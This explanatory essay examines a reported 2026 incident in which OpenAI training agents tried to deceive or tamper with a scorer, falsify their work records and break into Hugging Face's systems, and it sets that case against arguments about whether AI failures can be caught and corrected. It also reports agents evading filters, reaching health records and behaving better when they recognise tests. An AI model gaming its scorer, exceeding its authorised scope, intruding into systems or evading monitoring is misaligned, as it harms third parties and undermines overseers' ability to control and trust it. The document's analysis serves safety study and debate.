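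The agents soon worked out what the correct answers would look like. But they believed that the scorer, the program that marks the tasks, would also read the record of their work and reject answers they had obtained improperly. So they set up joint projects to deceive the scorer, tamper with it or falsify their records. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, hoping to find out how the scorer worked. They got into the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

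The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set it up to read their records, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

### What the agents were after

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. These included each agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

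| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. METR thinks the two motives were often hard to tell apart, but the difference is of some interest because a way to fool the scorer would help with every task, not just one as a stolen answer does.

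METR acknowledges weaknesses in its evidence. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and they did not have time to check the classifications in the table closely. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also copies of Sol, and the rest were copies of an internal research model. METR found that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that Sol had lied.

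### Just completing a task?

In late July, before METR published its findings, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have considered their work cheating. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On this reading, the agents had no aims of their own and were carrying out their assigned task with alarming thoroughness.

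METR's evidence contradicts the first part of this. The investigators checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often wrote that they were exceeding their instructions. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote, referring to Hugging Face's infrastructure. The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the task. One agent refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but continued the attack. Across all the transcripts, only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried.

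The claim that the agents were pursuing an assigned task is harder to dismiss, since nearly everything they did began as an attempt to get a passing score. But OpenAI had asked each agent to use a particular flaw, and it used the score only to measure whether the agent had succeeded.

An agent may be trying to solve a task as instructed or only to get the scorer to pass its answer. On a solvable task, an honest solution achieves both, so a good result doesn't reveal which aim the agent is pursuing. On an impossible task, only the second aim is still achievable. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other. Misbehaviour was concentrated on tasks where the agent couldn't achieve both aims, just as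 the CoinRun program ran past the coin only after the researchers moved it.

### Where the aim came from

In its technical report, OpenAI traces the behaviour to training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the attack.

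This is ordinary outer misalignment. Hawkins told Harris that engineers could put bad things into their machines but don't. OpenAI's engineers weren't trying to put anything bad into theirs. They had been finding and closing such loopholes for years, and say they have closed the vast majority of those they observed, but the model learned from the ones they missed.

Helping other agents is more puzzling, because it sometimes conflicted with the task. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, so that others could learn from the result. One agent wrote "Sacrifice rational" when others persuaded it to end its run early, although it still had a very large budget for further work.

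Nobody had told these agents to look after the group's welfare. OpenAI does train its models to work with copies of themselves through an official tool, and it believes the habit spread to situations where the tool was switched off. METR adds that agents may have taken messages from other agents as instructions. Many volunteers also thought they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing an answer improperly, so they had little to lose. These explanations are all plausible, and none requires anyone to have chosen the goal. The program that kept collecting worthless keys in Langosco and colleagues' maze had likewise turned a useful habit from training into something like a goal.

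That agents agreed to crash themselves for the sake of an experiment is also evidence against a general survival drive. The sacrifices fit a version of the instrumental convergence argument in which a system protects itself only when its survival is useful for something else. The incident gives more support to the other half of that argument, the gathering of resources. Two-thirds of the agents in the table were interested in infrastructure or login details, often without a clear idea of how these would help.

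### An unusual setting

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier. The main model was a prototype never meant for release, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its products use. OpenAI later measured how often a model would break into infrastructure during the same tasks, and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

That is a serious point in the sceptics' favour, because a fixed and independent aim would presumably depend less on the surroundings. But the original instructions had already told the agents which flaw to use, and the agents spent days getting round that restriction.

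The setting was also less contrived than the blackmail scenario. Nobody wrote it to tempt the models, and METR understood that researchers had not deliberately built the main model to show dangerous tendencies. The problem seems to extend beyond OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies.

The incident is a strong test of Hawkins's first improbability in one respect, because the agents knowingly ignored limits in their original orders, though nobody had designed them to. It is a weak test in another, because no person told them to stop while they were working, so it isn't known whether they would have ignored a later order. Agents sometimes obeyed one another. When one asked the board whether it should email a researcher to request access to data, another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first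 dropped it.

Only this case, of the three, provides real evidence on Hawkins's second claim. About 700 agents working together got into a real company's systems. That is far more than Hawkins would have expected of a chatbot in 2021, but well short of controlling the world's communications, production and transport. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, one of them misdiagnosed the failure as an overloaded service and waited. OpenAI's own systems stayed compromised for about another week, until the company found the breach and shut the agents down. Training pauses followed. Hawkins's second claim therefore still holds for the systems of 2026, though by a smaller margin than in 2021.

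### What would settle it

METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers.

A further experiment could rerun the same model, changing one condition at a time. Researchers could give it only solvable tasks, or make a passing score depend only on things it couldn't tamper with. They could also have a person with clear authority tell it to stop halfway through and make clear that this order takes priority. The experiment would have to look like ordinary work, because a model that recognised a test might behave better than usual.

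If the agents stopped when told to, and broke the rules only when it improved their scores, the sceptics would be largely right. The problem would be badly chosen rewards, and Hawkins could say that designers need to choose them better. If the agents evaded a clear order, or kept collecting access that no longer helped with any task, it would be very hard to argue that they had only the aims people gave them. To test the role-play explanation, researchers would need a different experiment, in which they trained two models identically except that they left stories about rogue AI out of one model's training text.

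Neither result would settle whether a more capable system could defeat people who tried to stop it. The best subject for studying the first question is the model that led the attack, but METR could not question it because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and denied access to researchers, including its own.

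## Can failures be found and corrected in time?

Up to a point, the attack on Hugging Face went as optimists expect AI failures to go, because OpenAI eventually found the breach and shut the agents down. Hoffman and Beato expect iterative deployment to make AI safer through corrections like this. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that such corrections can't continue all the way to superintelligence, because a superintelligence's first serious failure might leave nobody to correct it.

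### Bob the dictator

Yudkowsky and Soares call the central difficulty "navigating the gap between before and after", in a passage that Adler quotes in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their account, "before" is when an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, and "after" is when it could do both. Engineers have to align the system before, and the alignment has to hold after so that the system never tries either.

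Yudkowsky and Soares explain why testing can't close this gap in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement. Suppose a country is thinking of making a man called Bob its dictator, and first tries him out as mock dictator of a town. Bob knows the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour there shows very little about what he would do with an army.

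If researchers tricked a weak AI system into believing it could take over, they would only be testing how an easily fooled system responds to a fake opportunity. To apply the result to a superintelligence, they would need a theory of how an AI's mind changes as it becomes more capable, and they could not test that theory safely either.

The argument applies even if the weak system isn't deceiving anyone. Taking over may not be among its realistic options, so nothing in its behaviour reveals what it would do if it could. The CoinRun program wasn't deceiving anyone when it ran to the right, but its makers discovered what it had learned only when they moved the coin. Deceptive alignment would make the problem worse.

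### Viking 1 and the Mars Observer

In their tenth chapter, "A Cursed Problem", Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computers. Kraus explains the similarities: defects in a probe may appear only after launch, a nuclear reaction can escalate faster than operators can respond, and a secure computer has to withstand an intelligent opponent looking for unusual weaknesses.

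Yudkowsky develops the first comparison in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. NASA's engineers knew they could not repair the Viking 1 lander in person once it was on Mars, so they designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to help with its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

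The Mars Observer failed in a different way. NASA lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve and built up during eleven months in zero gravity, then exploded when the engine restarted. Testing in a vacuum chamber on Earth would not have reproduced that long period in zero gravity.

Viking 1 is the more useful example because its engineers had planned how to correct mistakes, and one mistake left them unable to carry out the plan. An AI system that interfered with its own monitoring would cause a similar problem. Some of the agents in the July 2026 incident worked on falsifying their records, though only to pass a test. The loss of Viking 1 shows that a means of correction can fail, but the lander had already operated on Mars for six years, so it doesn't show that such failures are usual.

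### Warnings that nobody acted on

The book's twelfth chapter, "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist", is about catastrophic risks that people in authority played down. Its main examples, according to the University of Texas ethics site Ethics Unwrapped, are Chernobyl and the Titanic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when authority figures insist a disaster can't happen, people have trouble believing in it even while it is happening. They blame money, the hope of glory, and the optimism that is normal in a young science. The site's reviewers don't feel qualified to judge whether superintelligence would kill everyone, but they agree that these pressures are driving AI developers forward recklessly.

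The book also uses the example of leaded petrol. At a one-day hearing in the United States in 1925, many experts warned that it was likely to harm health, according to Needleman and Gee in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Yet countries began to phase it out only in the 1970s. Kovarik (2005) writes in *ETHYL* that the industry ignored the early warnings.

Lead is a difficult example for anyone who relies on correction through use, because people had identified the danger about half a century before governments dealt with it. But governments did eventually act. Lead did enormous damage but never took away anyone's power to ban it, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to lose that power over AI.

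They chose disasters that authorities should have taken more seriously, so their examples are as selective as Hoffman and Beato's. Neither list shows how often such alarms turn out to be right.

The submersible Titan is a better test of the optimists' case because its owner was watching for signs of failure. Yudkowsky and Soares tell its story in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* OceanGate took paying customers down to the wreck of the Titanic in a carbon-fibre hull fitted with acoustic sensors and strain gauges. When critics said the hull would fail, the company answered that it was monitoring the hull.

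In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, told managers that the Titan's design was unsafe and that monitoring the hull wasn't enough, because it could fail in milliseconds. OceanGate fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. The Titan completed several more deep dives before it imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

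Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a warning is of little use to people who lack a theory of what it means. That is partly right, but at OceanGate, Lochridge understood the danger well enough to refuse to authorise crewed tests until somebody had scanned the hull for flaws. The company rejected his warning, which suggests that better science would not have been enough without somebody with the power to stop the dives.

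They add that experts could work out from the wreckage why the Titan failed, but after an AI catastrophe they still would not know what the system had been thinking. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is an intermediate case, because the agents had left a written record of their reasoning.

### One Bob or many

Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain why they expect a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI powerful enough to be fatal. If capability rises gradually, developers could use each generation to help align the next.

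*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, by an alignment researcher, gives the fullest version of this objection. The reviewer calls the book's outlook "binary" and argues that AI has improved quickly but continuously, with uneven skills, so different abilities will pass the human level at different times. People will also have better AI to help with defense and research. In computer security, for example, the reviewer expects noticeable gaps between AI that matches a top expert, AI that matches a top hacking team and AI that matches the most capable governments.

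The reviewer then rewrites the story of Bob. In this version, many Bobs start as interns and rise to manage teams, run a town and perhaps govern a province. The book's disaster would come as a surprise only if all of them hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The reviewer finds this very unlikely and expects increasingly large failures along the way. People might still explain those failures away, but they would then have had "many shots and missed them all".

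That last possibility brings the reviewer close to the book's chapter on ignored warnings. It is also a less hopeless prediction, because people who get many chances could use one of them.

In the discussion below the review, a defender of the book replies that moving gradually from survivable failures to fatal ones still leaves a gap to cross. This is true, but the size of the gap matters. A method that has worked on thirty generations of AI, each slightly more capable than the last, is more likely to work on the thirty-first than a method tried only on a chatbot.

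Another commenter describes a case where gradual progress would help much less. Suppose AI systems with hidden aims can avoid detection once they reach capability level *X*, but can't take over until a much higher level, *Y*. Researchers can study such systems only below *X*, but their methods have to work up to *Y*. The systems they catch may also be unrepresentative, since those systems were bad at hiding.

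This case requires patient systems. A system that expected a more capable successor with different aims might make an attempt with only a 10 percent chance of success, because it would not get a better chance. Its failure would give people a clear warning. Successive systems could wait if they were content for a later one to succeed in their place.

Carlsmith makes a different objection in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, that people do sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing. Engineers manage this by working in lower-stakes situations that are similar enough to the real one. Carlsmith doesn't deny that AI may be a harder case. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, he accepts that nobody can safely run a direct test of whether a system would go rogue given a real chance, but he thinks researchers could still learn a lot from its behaviour in other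 situations and from tools that examine its internal workings.

Yudkowsky answers that spacecraft engineers start from a design that should work according to well-understood physics, and their painstaking preparation is for surprises. He says nobody has such a design for a safe superintelligence, and compares present AI research to medieval alchemy, which had plenty of recipes but no sound theory of why they worked.

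This is the most persuasive part of his case. People have succeeded at projects that allowed only one attempt, so that limit alone doesn't make failure likely. It is much worse when nobody understands what they are attempting. An optimist therefore has to argue either that developers will get more than one attempt or that they will understand enough by the time it matters.

Even sympathetic readers think *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED) deals poorly with whether failures can be found and corrected in time. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* recommends the book to general readers as an account of the risk, but finds its argument unpersuasive because Yudkowsky and Soares leave crucial counterarguments unanswered. A critic quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED* suspects the real disagreement is over whether gradual progress gives people more than one chance to get alignment right.

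### Fifty imaginary releases

A simple calculation shows what that disagreement depends on. All the numbers in it are hypothetical, and nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose a developer releases *n* AI systems, one after another. Each has a probability *p* of failing seriously, and a share *r* of those failures is irreversible. The chance that a given release causes an irreversible failure is *p* times *r*, so the chance of at least one in *n* releases is

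1 − (1 − *pr*)^*n*

This formula assumes that *p* and *r* never change and that the releases are independent, so one failure doesn't affect the chance of another. With *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 50, the developer should expect about five serious failures in all. The first two rows of the table use the formula, and the other two let *p* or *r* change.

| Assumptions, with *p* = 0.1 at the start and 50 releases | Chance of an irreversible failure |
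|---|---|
| One failure in 100 is irreversible (*r* = 0.01) | About 5 percent |
| One failure in 10 is irreversible (*r* = 0.1) | About 39 percent |
| *r* = 0.1, but *p* falls by a tenth after every release | About 9 percent |
| No failure is irreversible until the last release, when every failure is | 10 percent |

Iteration works well in the first row because people can still respond after nearly every failure. It works fairly well in the third row, where developers learn from each release and cut the risk from 39 percent to 9 percent. But more capable systems may also do harm that is harder to undo. If *p* halves while *r* doubles, the risk from a release stays the same.

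The last row is closest to Yudkowsky and Soares's view. People can recover from any failure in the first 49 releases, so the whole risk comes from the fiftieth. Experience with the earlier systems helps only if it lowers *p* for that release. The optimists expect it to, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect *p* to be far higher than 0.1 by then because the conditions will have changed.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Systems built by the same methods may share a flaw, and a company under commercial pressure may repeat a mistake. OceanGate's dives were not independent either. Every dive strained the same hull, so a successful dive made the next one more dangerous even though it looked like evidence of safety.

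### What OpenAI caught

OpenAI's response to its failures in 2026 is good evidence that a company can stop when something goes wrong. In August it announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month. In September an agent in another training run got past a filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with software tools.

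OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Kurzweil's market argument would have led readers to expect pressure to release the model, at least until customers noticed a fault, but OpenAI shelved it before they could.

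These decisions support testing and restraint more than wide use, because OpenAI didn't need billions of customers to discover the faults. They also show that one round of correction wasn't enough. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused, investigated and strengthened its safeguards, but an agent evaded its controls again about two months after the attack. The *p* in the calculation may have fallen, but it was not close to zero. These failures provide no direct evidence about what happens when people can't stop a failure, because people could still stop all of them.

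Optimists got a different kind of support from an August 2026 study in which automated researchers, AI systems that do research, mitigated all ten of the alignment failures they targeted. Kraus had called the use of AI in alignment research perhaps the most important reason for optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI capable of discovering how to align a superintelligence would itself be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right.

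The result counts against a sweeping version of that reply, since systems well short of superintelligence did useful alignment work. But the researchers worked on failures that somebody had already identified. Finding an unknown failure is harder, and mitigating a failure may only make it rarer. Ten successes are also a small sample. If the true success rate were 75 percent and the ten attempts were independent, all ten would succeed about 6 percent of the time.

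### What OpenAI missed

A failure can't be corrected until somebody notices it. In June 2026 OpenAI's AI gained access to files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI didn't learn of this until August. A developer that released a new version every month could have released two more in that time. The delay didn't make the failure irreversible, but a more capable system could do much more to make itself hard to stop if it went unnoticed for two months.

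The case also counts against the hope that failures will become obvious as they grow. Access to government health records is a serious breach, yet the company responsible for the system didn't know about it for weeks.

Tests can also miss faults because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave better when they do. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found this in a 2025 study with OpenAI. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real situations of a certain kind. If it recognises 80 percent of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, testers will measure a rate of 2 percent. The developer will think it has fixed most of the problem, although the model is as dangerous in use as before.

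Yudkowsky and Soares expected this difficulty. They write that current systems still sometimes mistake tests for reality, but that this period is already ending. They also admit that researchers can't easily tell strategic planning from role-play. This is a problem for both sides, because it makes worrying results easy to dismiss and reassuring ones hard to trust.

Reading a model's reasoning can help with this problem, because the model may write down that it thinks it is in a test. METR relied on such records in the Hugging Face case. However, the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. If this trend continues, investigators of the next incident may see what the agents did but have much less evidence of why.

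So the evidence from 2026 supports the optimists' view that a company will act when it finds a serious fault, at least in OpenAI's case. It is much less favourable to the view that the company will find the fault promptly, and a willingness to pause does little good until it does.

### Testing whether fixes carry over

The reviewer in *A non-review* complains that no experiment seems able to change Yudkowsky and Soares's minds, because they can always say that it took place before the gap. When the reviewer asked what evidence would count, a commenter who shares many of the pair's worries gave two examples. Either models could get close to zero failures on safety tests within their abilities, including never deleting a user's whole codebase and never lying in their reasoning, or researchers could fully explain the workings of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards.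 The commenter said that this probably wouldn't change their own overall view but would shift their expectations substantially. In 2026, OpenAI's models were nowhere near meeting the safety test condition.

In the story at the centre of the book, an AI called Sable becomes dangerous during a single 16-hour run on 200,000 chips. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Part II* that the story isn't a forecast. The reviewer predicts that no alignment method will work one day and fail completely after a run like that. If a developer ever saw such a collapse, even in a system too weak to do much harm, it would be strong evidence for the book's argument.

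A more systematic test would follow one safety method across several generations of models. Before training each new model, the developer would publish the failure rate it expected with the method in place. Outside researchers would then measure the actual rate in situations that resembled ordinary work and that the developer hadn't seen. They could also plant faults without telling the developer's monitoring team and measure how long the team took to find them.

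If the predictions stayed accurate as models gained new abilities, and the team found planted faults in hours rather than months, developers would have good reason to trust that they could correct failures in at least the next generation. They would have reason to stop well before reaching a system they couldn't control if the errors grew with each generation. Neither result would test the method on a system that could take over. But developers who had predicted several generations correctly would begin with an understanding closer to that of NASA's engineers, and they would be taking a smaller step into unfamiliar conditions.
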